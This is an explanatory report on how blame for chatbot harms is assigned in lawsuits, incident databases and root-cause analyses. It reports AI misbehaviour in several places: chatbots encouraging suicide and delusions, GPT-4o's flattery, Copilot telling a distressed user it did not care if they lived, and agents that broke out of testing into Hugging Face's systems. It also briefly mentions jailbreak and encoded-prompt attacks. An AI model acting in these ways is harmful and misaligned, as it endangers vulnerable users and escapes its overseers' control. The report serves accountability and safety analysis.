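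Goldman, a law professor who strongly opposes the ruling, thinks the distinction between design and content is illusory. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design is a form of expression. His objection is strongest for features such as a character's claim to be human, which is both a design choice and a statement. It is weaker for the missing age checks and reporting tools that Conway cited, because a court can describe those without quoting any conversation.

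The ruling established very little about the facts, because at that stage a judge has to assume the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a lawsuit. No jury ever tested the allegations. Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this case and several others in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Settling spared the companies a public trial over what they had known.

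Google's earlier safety concerns added to its legal risk. Character.AI's founders had developed an earlier chatbot at Google, and according to the complaint, Google refused to release it in 2021 because of its safety policies. Some employees had worried that people would read too much meaning into a machine's words. Conway found that these allegations could support the inference that Google knew the later product was defective. A claimant could therefore use the kind of warning a careful company would want its employees to give. Goldman notes that the judge could not yet consider anything Google or Character.AI had done afterwards to reduce the risk. A company that records a concern should therefore also record how it responded.

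A company might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law under which online services are generally not liable as publishers of information that somebody else provides. It protects a social network from most claims over its users' posts. It does not cover content the company helped create, and many lawyers doubt that it covers chatbot answers, because a chatbot composes its own sentences. The law still gives a company a reason to attribute an answer to the user's prompt or to text from the web. Saying that it trained the chatbot to answer that way would be more useful to other developers, but it would make the company sound like a co-author of the answer.

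### Reports, repairs and lawyers

A company also has to decide what to write down after an incident. American law protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice and, separately, documents prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so opposing lawyers can still ask an engineer under oath when the team learned of a fault. But a written analysis of that fault may stay secret if the company's lawyers commissioned it.

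The protection depends on why the document exists. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. To keep an investigation secret, a company therefore has to separate it from its normal work of finding and repairing faults. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from putting recommendations in writing and restricted who could see the conclusions. If chatbot companies work the same way, the engineers who most need an analysis may never read it.

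The law protects repairs more than explanations. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. Without this rule, a company might leave a dangerous product unrepaired for fear that fixing it would be seen as an admission of fault. The claimant can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safeguard was feasible if the company disputes this.

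California's version of the rule is narrower because the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that it does not apply to strict product liability. The court reasoned that mass producers have enough other reasons to fix their products. Families suing OpenAI in California's courts could try to use safeguards OpenAI added later as evidence that ChatGPT had been defective. The rule would still apply to a negligence claim, so the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product becomes more important.

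Neither version protects a company's public account of what went wrong. Courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it, and many federal courts do not count an investigation or a report as a repair. A court may exclude "We have restored the filter" but let the jury hear "we released the update without testing it in long conversations". Expressing sympathy carries less legal risk than either statement. California does not allow condolences after an accident to be used as evidence of liability, but it does not extend that protection to an accompanying admission of fault. A company that follows these incentives will express sympathy and repair the chatbot without publicly explaining what went wrong.

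The table applies these considerations to the six kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Effect on reputation | Effect in an American lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| User | Helps if the public sees an attack, backfires if the user was a child or in distress | Can reduce or bar payment, but defeats a claim only in extreme cases |
| Model | Makes the harm look accidental and the product unreliable | Some of the AI's share may leak to the user or victim, but admitting a known flaw raises the question of warnings |
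| Faulty change | Sounds temporary, less convincing each time | Concedes that the company controlled the cause |
| Employee or supplier | Makes the fault look isolated | Saves little if an employee was at fault, more if a supplier was |
| Own decision | Costly at first, a good basis for trust | Gives the claimant a quotable admission |
| Nothing | Best if true, worst if disproved | Contests causation, which the claimant has to prove |

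When a company blames an incident on its own decisions, it gives other developers the most useful explanation, but also the one its lawyers have the most reason to resist.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Families and states have since brought more of these explanations before the courts. The coordinated California proceeding that includes the Raines' suit is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents several claimants, announced three more suits in October, and the details given here come only from the claimants' side. One suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after what his family describes as three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that he had no history of mental-health problems. If that is right, OpenAI could not point, as it did with Adam Raine, to risks that predated ChatGPT.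 The other two claimants say that the chatbot drove them into psychosis.

States can sue without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, because their consumer-protection laws prohibit misleading the public. A company's statements about safety can therefore be the violation. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Florida is also running a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT gave weapons advice to the suspect in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the crime and said the chatbot gave only information that was already widely available. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Флорида звинувачує OpenAI та Сем Альтмана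 у створенні небезпеки для дітей*, notes that the state's 83-page complaint relies largely on news articles and other public reports, so it adds little to what outsiders could already check.

*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to Florida state court in September. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case. Later that month, the state asked for an order to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside safeguards, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

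On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long passages of text. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice. They also cite some models' flattery of users as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate people and make them dependent. In its post-mortem on GPT-4o, OpenAI had called the flattery unintended. The states and OpenAI agree that the flattery occurred but disagree about whether it was deliberate, which internal records would help to settle.

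OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on the service on average, and nearly nine in ten of them used it for learning, information or productivity. An average is little evidence about the few who talk to a chatbot for hours. The company had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and all the allegations may predate it, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of its protections did not work as intended.

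The eight states also used OpenAI's admissions about an incident in July, in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California built its lawsuit of November 2026 around that attack. The case concerns experiments rather than chatbot conversations, but it raises the same question of blame. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the image of "rogue" AI systems. It alleges that the attack, which the public had heard described as a machine's misbehaviour, was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

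The California Attorney General's Office had served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If both allegations are accurate, the state is using what OpenAI disclosed as evidence of danger and its refusal to disclose more as evidence of obstruction.

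## What do incident databases record about cause and blame?

Researchers, regulators and engineers who want to compare hundreds of incidents use public databases, because lawsuits take years and cover only a few incidents. Three common ones are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three rely mainly on news reports, so their entries on causes usually repeat what journalists wrote. Those journalists often had little more than the company's statement and a user's screenshots.

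### How a news report becomes an entry

A research assistant found most of the early entries in the AI Incident Database by searching Google for keywords from links that others had collected and reading the promising results on the first three pages. Anyone can now submit a report through a web form, and editors decide whether to include it. AIAAIC also accepts public submissions.

Each entry in the AI Incident Database names a developer, a deployer and a harmed party. One entry concerns Martin Bernklau, a court reporter whom Microsoft's Copilot reportedly accused of crimes he had covered. The database puts "Alleged" before the sentence that names Microsoft as developer and deployer. These fields record who was involved, but not why Copilot made the accusation.

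Editors can also group similar cases as "variants", which the AI Incident Database defines as incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system. This requires knowing the causes, which several people who work on the database say is hard (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Reports of repeated failures often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one failure from another. Some facts are known only inside the company, and others are lost for good, for example because the logs recorded too little. Paeth and colleagues add that causation can be unknowable in principle, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI system.

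The OECD monitor uses language models for most of the work that editors do at other incident databases. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Two OpenAI models pick out the incidents and hazards. A third writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, which the system selects by each outlet's rank in its country. The OECD does not verify what the articles report.

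The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event and is likely to list later ones as a separate event. Its record of an incident is therefore more likely to include a company's first statement than its considered explanation. OpenAI, for instance, published its full account of the flattering GPT-4o update eight days after the rollout began.

### Labels for technical causes

The AI Incident Database also hosts taxonomies, which are sets of labels that researchers add to the entries. One of them, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), focuses on causes. Its designers, Pittaras and McGregor, acknowledge in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed, so they have annotators start with what is easiest to establish.

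An annotator first records the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the news. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and uses the technology in those systems, along with expert knowledge, to infer the likely methods. A second search, by both goal and methods, helps identify the likely technical failure.

Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate this with a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them". The system's goal was clearly translation, and a news report mentioned that Facebook had switched to neural networks. Similar translation errors elsewhere, and what experts know about languages with little training data, suggested that the error occurred because the system had too few examples to learn from and those it had were skewed.

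Annotators mark every label as either "known", if it almost certainly applies, or "potential", if it probably does. They also attach the passage that supports the label and can explain their reasoning. When they had worked through about 12% of the database, roughly half the labels were "known" and half were "potential".

Marking inferences as "potential" is useful because readers can discount them or check the reasoning, but mistakes can still spread. Annotators consult earlier labels for similar systems, so one wrong guess about a chatbot could influence many later ones. The repeated label would then look like a pattern in the incidents, even though it came partly from annotators relying on earlier labels.

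GMF also covers few chatbots. By 2024, annotators had applied it to 188 of more than 750 incidents, and the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists chatbot as the system's known goal in only 18 incidents. The most common known failure is "generalization failure" (68 incidents), in which a system does badly in conditions that differ from its training.

GMF includes only technical causes. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with a database that also includes harm without any technical failure, such as a deepfake that worked as its maker intended. Company decisions are also out of scope, so a GMF label could describe how GPT-4o learned to flatter, but not OpenAI's decision to release it despite the testers' doubts.

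### AI, human or other

The other causal taxonomy in the database comes from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Sidhu and colleagues point out that its designers made it to classify risks (things that might go wrong) and that others later applied it to incidents. It has three fields, and the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives the number of incidents under each label.

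| Field | What it describes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Who or what is presented as the main cause | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was expected | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | When the risk is presented as occurring | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

On these figures, AI is the main cause of 71% of the incidents. The definitions explain much of that share, so it is weaker support for companies that blame the model than it seems. Annotators apply the label "AI" when the risk arises from something the system did, such as generating harmful content, and almost every chatbot incident fits that description. The definition also refers to the cause as "presented", so if news reports repeat a company's explanation, an annotator can follow the rules and still record the company's view.

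The label "human" is even less useful for assigning blame, because it covers both developers who choose poor training data and users who misuse the system. The dispute after a chatbot incident is often about which of them was to blame.

The timing field has a similar weakness. It lists 97% of incidents as occurring after deployment because that is when the public gets hurt, but the flaw that caused an incident may have arisen much earlier. GPT-4o learned to flatter in training, yet its flattery would probably still be listed as a failure after deployment.

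There are 416 incidents labelled intentional but only 289 with a human or "other" cause. If the intent and cause fields cover the same incidents, as their equal totals suggest, at least 127 incidents are labelled both intentional and mainly caused by AI. Some of these may involve people who used AI to get exactly what they wanted, and naming the AI as the cause would then hide the person responsible. Software assigned at least some of the labels, including those on the Bernklau entry, which are marked "Machine-Classified".

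### How often companies respond

In 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging reports that contained a response from a developer or deployer. They hoped companies would supply the technical details missing from the news, and planned to use the database's website to praise those that did.

Richards and colleagues downloaded the database on March 10, 2025, when it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 reports (3.4%) as responses, and these belonged to only 48 incidents. One incident had 28 of them, and 25 incidents had one each. The researchers then read all 638 reports about the 48 incidents to see who had responded and how.

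Only five of the tagged reports met the editors' own definition, which requires an official public response from an organisation or person allegedly responsible. The paper gives the total as 163 in one place and 64 in another, but 64 is probably a slip, because five out of 163 matches its finding that 97% of the tagged reports did not qualify. None of the five appeared to have come directly from a company.

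The official responses included Microsoft's apology for Tay, an incident report from the operator of a security robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping centre, and a Google statement about Gemini's pictures. Richards and colleagues found that companies promised improvement in these responses without explaining what they had learned or would do differently. For Gemini, this finding refers to a short statement on X. In a later blog post, Google identified two faults, though it was vague about how they arose.

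Many of the other tagged reports described reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers. The rest contained what the researchers call indirect acknowledgement, meaning statements that companies gave when a journalist or regulator contacted them. These often blamed a third party or the user. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher replied that an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. A company whose software predicted sepsis much less accurately than advertised pointed out that hospitals could adjust it. The paper gives no count of the indirect statements that shifted blame, so "often" is the researchers' impression from reading them.

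Richards and colleagues found that incidents were less likely to have a response when a single company was both developer and deployer, even though nobody else could be asked to explain. These incidents made up 45% of the database but 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses.

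This comparison is weaker evidence about companies than it looks. Nearly all the tagged responses were unofficial, so it partly measures how strongly everyone else reacted. The difference could also be chance, since a third of the 48 incidents is 16 and 45% would have been about 22, only six more.

The researchers' comparisons of individual cases are more informative. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended users, but it opened an investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. The researchers also found no responses from large technology companies when a third-party business had deployed their language models. This is consistent with developers preferring to let their customers do the explaining, but a few cases cannot show that this was the reason.

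Richards and colleagues describe further limits of the sample. News outlets prefer surprising or controversial events. Almost all the reports are in English, and only a small fraction of published stories reach the database. A handful of people submitted hundreds of reports each, and one of them described stopping when the articles contained nothing new or when time ran out. The number of reports on an incident therefore depends partly on how much time a submitter has. The percentages describe the database and can't be taken as rates for all AI incidents.

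De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) report in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* that the database had grown to 1,256 incidents and 6,163 reports by November 2025. They did not count the official responses again. A new count might find more than five, because OpenAI and Anthropic published their detailed post-mortems after March 2025.

### How Microsoft's explanation became the recorded cause

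In February 2024, the data scientist Colin Fraser published a conversation in which he asked Microsoft's Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for, then that maybe he didn't. On Reddit, a user who said they had post-traumatic stress disorder shared a similar exchange, in which they asked Copilot to leave out emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, did it three more times, and wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died.

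Microsoft investigated and blamed users. Its spokesperson said the behaviour was limited to a few prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", Davalos and Bass (2024) reported in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*. The company added that people using Copilot as intended would not experience it. Fraser told the reporters there had been nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about what he did.

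The full conversation gives each side some support. Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm* notes that Fraser, who worked at Meta, once sent more than two dozen questions in a single message. He also implied that Copilot had called itself the Joker, though he had never asked about the character. Those messages look like attempts to confuse it. But Copilot had behaved badly from the start, using emojis in all six of its replies after Fraser asked it to avoid them because they gave him panic attacks.

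The summary in the OECD monitor's entry, *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts*, presents Microsoft's side of this dispute as fact. It states that the incidents were "caused by prompt injection techniques that bypassed safety filters", without attributing the claim to Microsoft. Further down, the entry's explanation of why the event counts as an incident mentions that at least one user reported harmful answers without any such manipulation. A language model wrote both passages, and the site states that its entries do not represent the OECD's official views.

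The claim may have lost its source when a model summarized the news coverage. The Microsoft statement that Davalos and Bass quote does not contain the words "prompt injection". The reporters added the term to explain what Microsoft was alleging, and made clear that the allegation was the company's. Their article may not have been among the three behind the summary, but any similar report would have allowed the same error, since a model that shortens "Microsoft said users caused this" can easily drop "Microsoft said".

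The term itself also misleads, because it usually means hidden instructions, and Fraser typed his messages openly into his own conversation.

A second entry, the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024), covers the same replies but handles the dispute better, presenting manipulation as Microsoft's claim and adding that users reported harmful answers in ordinary use. A third, the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024), is mainly about prompts that made Copilot act like a god demanding obedience, and attributes that behavior to malicious manipulation. The monitor therefore records one set of replies twice with different causes. Its entries have fields for the industry, the type of harm and the people affected, but none for the cause or who asserted it, so the cause appears only in the prose.

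The recorded cause matters because it suggests what to fix. If crafted prompts caused the incident, the fix is to detect and block them, and Microsoft said it had strengthened its filters to do so. But it is at least as plausible that Copilot was doing what language models ordinarily do, which is to continue the text in front of them. Once it had used an emoji after reading that doing so would cause pain, the conversation resembled one with a cruel speaker, and a cruel reply fitted better than another apology.

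Both published conversations included nearly the same request about emojis, so one user may have copied a known trick from the other, which would support Microsoft's account. But someone distressed by emojis could have sent that request in good faith. In that case, the weakness would be Copilot's failure to follow a simple instruction, and a filter for suspicious prompts would either miss the request or block a reasonable one. Testers could have checked for this failure in minutes by sending the request on its own.

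### A study that blames developers

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues studied incidents from the AI Incident Database in which people used AI at work. They did not rely on the companies' explanations, and they found a very different distribution of fault. They proposed that harm often follows when an AI system's traits differ from those workers need, for example when a lawyer needs a practical system but uses an imaginative one.

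They first used GPT-5 to pick out workplace incidents, and it found 286. They also surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers (individual engineers, not companies) about 171 work tasks. For a task they knew, participants rated which of two opposite traits an AI system should have, across 12 pairs such as fast or explainable.

The model then matched the tasks to the incidents, which left 214 incidents with 482 "task occurrences", since one incident can involve several tasks. For each occurrence, the model used the news reports to classify whether the AI had shown a trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened if it had shown the opposite trait. By this test, unwanted traits caused 179 of the 214 incidents (84%) and affected 378 task occurrences.

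In the last step, the researchers attributed each problem to developers if the surveyed developers had preferred the trait that workers did not want, and to other causes if both groups had wanted the same thing. They attributed 293 task occurrences to developers and 85 to other causes. The paper reports the developers' share as 73.6%, although 293 out of 378 is 77.5%.

Either figure helps correct a record in which users are often blamed, but the rule behind it is weak. The paper describes an unwanted trait as something developers "deliberately designed" because surveyed developers said they would prefer it. Those developers had not built the systems in the incidents and were asked only about the task in general. The team that built the system may have wanted the opposite and failed to achieve it.

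The rule also excuses developers too easily. If everyone agrees that a legal assistant should not invent court cases and it does so anyway, the rule assigns the fault to "other causes", even if the company barely tested the assistant. GPT-4o is a good example, although it was not a workplace case. OpenAI had prohibited flattery in writing, and presumably few users wanted to be misled. The rule would therefore not place the developers at fault, although OpenAI itself admitted to making the wrong call. The rule bases fault on what developers wanted and leaves out Malle's other test, whether they should and could have prevented the harm.

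The figure of 84% needs caution too. The most common mismatch, found in 58.8% of the affected task occurrences, was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any wrong answer can be called imprecise, and almost any incident would have turned out differently if the answer had been right. Two researchers reviewed a sample of the model's judgements and agreed closely with them, but they were reviewing answers it had already given and relied on the same news reports. Their agreement shows that the model's interpretation of the articles was close to their own, but the articles could still be wrong about the cause. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues accept that their method cannot establish causation in the way an experiment could.

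The researchers also warn that the database leaves out some harms. Excessive politeness accounted for only 0.4% of the affected task occurrences, even though other research has linked overly agreeable chatbots to severe mental health harm. They suggest that such harm takes time to appear and may not make the news.

The study's best evidence about responsibility came from reading individual cases closely. Amazon used an automated system to manage and dismiss drivers in its Flex delivery programme, and the system penalised some of them for traffic and bad weather. The researchers quote an engineer who said people inside Amazon thought the programme's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage". If that is accurate, the company knew about the harm and accepted it. The engineers in the survey all held non-managerial jobs, so their preferences could not have shown what a company's managers knew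 or accepted.

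## What would a root-cause analysis find that a public statement leaves out?

A public statement about a chatbot incident often names a single cause, while a root-cause analysis usually finds several. Investigators use internal records to work backwards from the harmful reply, asking what made each event possible. In *The Field Guide*, the safety researcher Dekker (2017) denies that accidents have a root or primary cause, because each results from several factors that are all necessary and only together sufficient. This report uses "root causes" to mean contributing factors whose correction prevents similar incidents, which is compatible with Dekker's view as long as nobody expects to find just one.

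*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that every technique rests on assumptions about how accidents happen, and that these assumptions shape its results. For example, four of the five dominoes in the 1930s domino model mainly concern the person, so an investigator who uses it will tend to find a person at fault.

### Three harmful replies a month

The company and the figures in this example are invented. People have 100,000 conversations a month with the company's chatbot, and 2% of these are long. A harmful reply, such as encouragement to somebody who is considering suicide, occurs in 1 in 1,000 long conversations and 1 in 100,000 short ones. The expected monthly number is:

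2,000 × 1/1,000 + 98,000 × 1/100,000 = 2 + 0.98 = 2.98

Long conversations therefore account for 2% of use and about two thirds of the harm.

Suppose the company blames the three users involved and bans them. Even if each would have had ten more long conversations next month, the ban removes only 30 of the 2,000, and the expected number falls from 2.98 to 2.95. Wolvaardt (2019), in *Blame does not keep patients safe*, argues that in hospitals, too, the next person in the job will repeat the error if the system doesn't change. If the company instead makes long conversations as safe as short ones, the expected number falls to one.

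The calculation assumes that the risk depends on the length of a conversation and not on who is typing. If a few people deliberately provoked most of the harmful replies, month after month, banning them would work much better. The company could check whether the same accounts keep appearing, which a journalist who knows of three cases cannot do.

The company could also misread chance variation. If harmful replies occur independently of one another, about one month in five will have at most one harmful reply even when nothing has changed, and the ban will seem to have worked. After a real repair, about 8% of months will still have three or more. Testing is quicker. If staff ran 3,000 realistic long conversations and the rate of harm had not changed, they would have only a 5% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

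### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, engineers put the harmful event at the top and write its immediate causes underneath. They join the causes with an AND gate if all of them have to happen, or an OR gate if any one is enough. Then they repeat the step for each cause. They leave an event "undeveloped", as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, if its causes are outside the scope of the analysis or they lack the data to go further. For the invented chatbot, the upper part of the tree could look like this:

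- A harmful reply reaches the user (AND)
  - The model writes a harmful reply (OR)
    - The user tricks the model
    - The model makes an error unrelated to length
    - The model's safety training weakens in a long conversation (AND)
      - The conversation runs long
      - The training covered only short conversations
  - The filter fails to block the reply

Engineers next look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the event at the top of the tree. This tree has three: a trick and a filter failure; an unrelated error and a filter failure; and a long conversation, inadequate training and a filter failure. The trick is in only one set, but the filter failure is in all three, so a better filter would help no matter what the user had done.

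The tree does not yet include the company's decisions. Perhaps its release rules never required a test in long conversations. That would explain why nobody noticed the gap in the training or the filter's poor performance in such conversations. Engineers call this a common cause, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) has a section on how to model it.

Fault trees suit machines whose parts break. Thomas, an engineer at MIT, argues that fault trees overlook flawed requirements, harmful interactions between components, and software errors. In the example, no part has broken. The filter may read one message at a time by design, and fail only when the danger is spread over many messages.

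Analysts have begun to apply root-cause analysis to AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration in which Simon Mylius used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports and build fault trees. The inferred causes are useful hypotheses, but a fault tree built from reports that repeat a company's explanation will probably include that explanation.

### Layers of defence

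The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and each has holes. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in Reason's model open and close at random, and harm follows when they line up.

An investigator who uses the model lists the barriers, finds the hole in each, and asks how long each hole had been there. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that Reason distinguished active failures, which are errors and violations by front-line workers, from latent failures, such as poor management decisions and flawed technology. If a safety employee at the invented company dismissed an alert about one of the conversations, that was an active failure. The missing test was a latent failure and may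 have been there for years.

A user in distress is part of the hazard, not a front-line worker or one of the barriers. The barriers exist because some users will be in distress and others will try to cause trouble, so blaming the user treats the hazard as a failed defence.

Chatbots differ from the Swiss cheese model in one important way, because the holes in their barriers may not open independently. Suppose that in short conversations a chatbot writes a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the filter misses 1 in 10 of those, so 1 in 100,000 replies is harmful and reaches the user. In long conversations, the chatbot writes a harmful reply 1 time in 500 and the filter misses half, so the rate is 1 in 1,000. An engineer who knew how often the chatbot wrote harmful replies in long conversations, but had tested the filter only on short ones, would expect 1 in 5,000. That estimate is five times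 too low because long conversations weaken both barriers.

The same figures help in choosing a repair. Restoring only the filter's performance in long conversations would reduce the monthly number from about 3 to 1.4, and restoring only the model's would reduce it to 1.1.

### Leveson's systems approach

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control and not as a chain of broken parts. Her method, Causal Analysis based on STAMP (CAST), has nine steps, which can be condensed to five:

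1. Name the hazard and the safety rule that should have contained it.
2. Map who had to enforce that rule, from the machine's operators up to managers and regulators, and what information reached them.
3. Establish the events and the immediate technical failures.
4. Move up one level at a time, asking why each level allowed the failure below it.
5. Look for poor communication and for safeguards that weakened over time, then recommend changes.

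At each level, the investigator records what people were responsible for, what they did, what they wrongly believed, and the circumstances in which they made their decisions. Leveson starts from the assumption that most people mean well, so a decision that looks foolish now probably made sense given the information available then.

Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, applied CAST to the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, no part of the aircraft had failed. The crew took off in the dark from the wrong runway, which was too short. They had not checked the runway's direction against their compass, and they had talked about other things for 40 seconds, which the rules forbade.

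Nelson looked beyond the pilots' actions and found conditions that punishing the crew would not have changed. Construction had changed the route to the runway, and the crew's chart did not show the change. The airport had faxed Comair a notice, but the airline's procedures left it out of the crew's papers. A single tired controller was doing two jobs and did not check where the aircraft was. The aviation authority had asked for two controllers, but only verbally. The airport had complied fully with federal rules at its last three inspections.

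For the invented chatbot, an investigator would ask the manager who approved the release the same questions. She was responsible for stopping unsafe versions, but she approved this one because she had a deadline and believed that short test conversations represented real use. To correct this, the company would have to change what its tests cover and who can delay a launch, since a new manager would face the same test results and deadline.

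### Where does the analysis stop?

Every cause has a cause, so investigators have to stop somewhere. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, Rasmussen observes that the causes people identify after an accident depend on a pragmatic "stop-rule". Leveson adds that when the aim is to assign blame, the search often ends at the first person or thing that seems suitable. The company then corrects only that culprit.

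To extend the example, suppose the company had recently given its chatbot a memory, which raised the share of long conversations from 1% to 2%. Suppose also that an engineer had skipped a review before the update, although the review did not cover long conversations. The analysis would then end at a different point for each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Where the analysis stops | Likely response | Expected harmful replies next month |
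|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It never starts | None | 3.0 |
| User | Three people broke the terms | Ban them | 2.95 |
| Model | Language models make mistakes | Add a general warning | About 3.0 |
| Employee | An engineer skipped a review | Discipline the engineer | 3.0 |
| Faulty change | The update lengthened conversations | Withdraw the update | 2.0 |
| Own decision | Nobody had to test long conversations | Test them and repair what fails | 1.0 |

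Withdrawing the update helps, but each long conversation remains as risky as before, and the next feature that keeps people talking will bring the harm back. MIT OpenCourseWare compares this kind of repair to a game of "whack a mole". An analysis of the company's own decisions can also stop too early. If managers conclude only that they launched too soon, they may delay the next launch by a month and still not test long conversations.

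Leveson uses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, after a seal failed, to show what an analysis misses if it stops too early. Redesigning the seal alone would have left NASA with the same pressure to launch, poor reporting of problems and ineffective safety programme. The investigators did look beyond the seal, and NASA made or attempted many changes on their recommendations. But when a piece of foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003, many of the organisational causes were similar. A deep analysis makes lasting repairs possible, but someone still has to make those repairs and maintain them.

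An investigation can go too deep and end with a cause, such as "competition" or "human nature", that no company can correct. Leveson recommends a criterion from the safety researcher William Haddon, who ranked countermeasures by how much future harm they would prevent rather than by how important each cause had been. Haddon suggested concentrating on the factors that are easiest to change, that the organisation controls most, and whose correction would prevent large classes of accidents. The missing test meets all three conditions.

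Where people stop looking for causes also depends on their rank. In studies that Leveson reviews, people high in an organisation tended to blame workers for accidents, while those lower down more often blamed the organisation. Senior staff usually approve a company's public statements, so a statement that traces an incident no further than a user or an engineer deserves some suspicion for that reason alone.

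### What records would an investigator need?

Ezell and colleagues wrote their framework for AI agents, but much of it also applies to chatbots. They divide contributing factors into three classes:

- System factors, which stay the same from one use to the next: the training data and human feedback, the learning method, the system prompt, and the "scaffolding", or code that connects the model to users and tools.
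- Contextual factors, which vary with the situation: an unclear or conflicting task, a faulty tool, or information that is missing, false or malicious.
- Cognitive errors, which are visible faults in how the system handles a task: it overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out its choice incorrectly.

Calling a failure "cognitive" helps investigators group it with similar failures. It does not mean that the system has a human mind. For example, some models refuse a malicious request in plain text but comply when the user encodes it, which suggests that they failed to understand the input rather than deliberately chose to help.

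One factor can belong to more than one class. The researchers advise investigators to choose the class that best helps them find a possible fix. In the invented case, the conversation's length is a contextual factor, the training that covered only short conversations is a system factor, and the reply that failed to account for the user's distress is a cognitive error.

To decide which factors were present, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and its changes, and information about any tools. In serious cases, they may also need access to the same version of the model to re-create the incident. The table shows how these needs apply to the example.

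| Record | What it could settle | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
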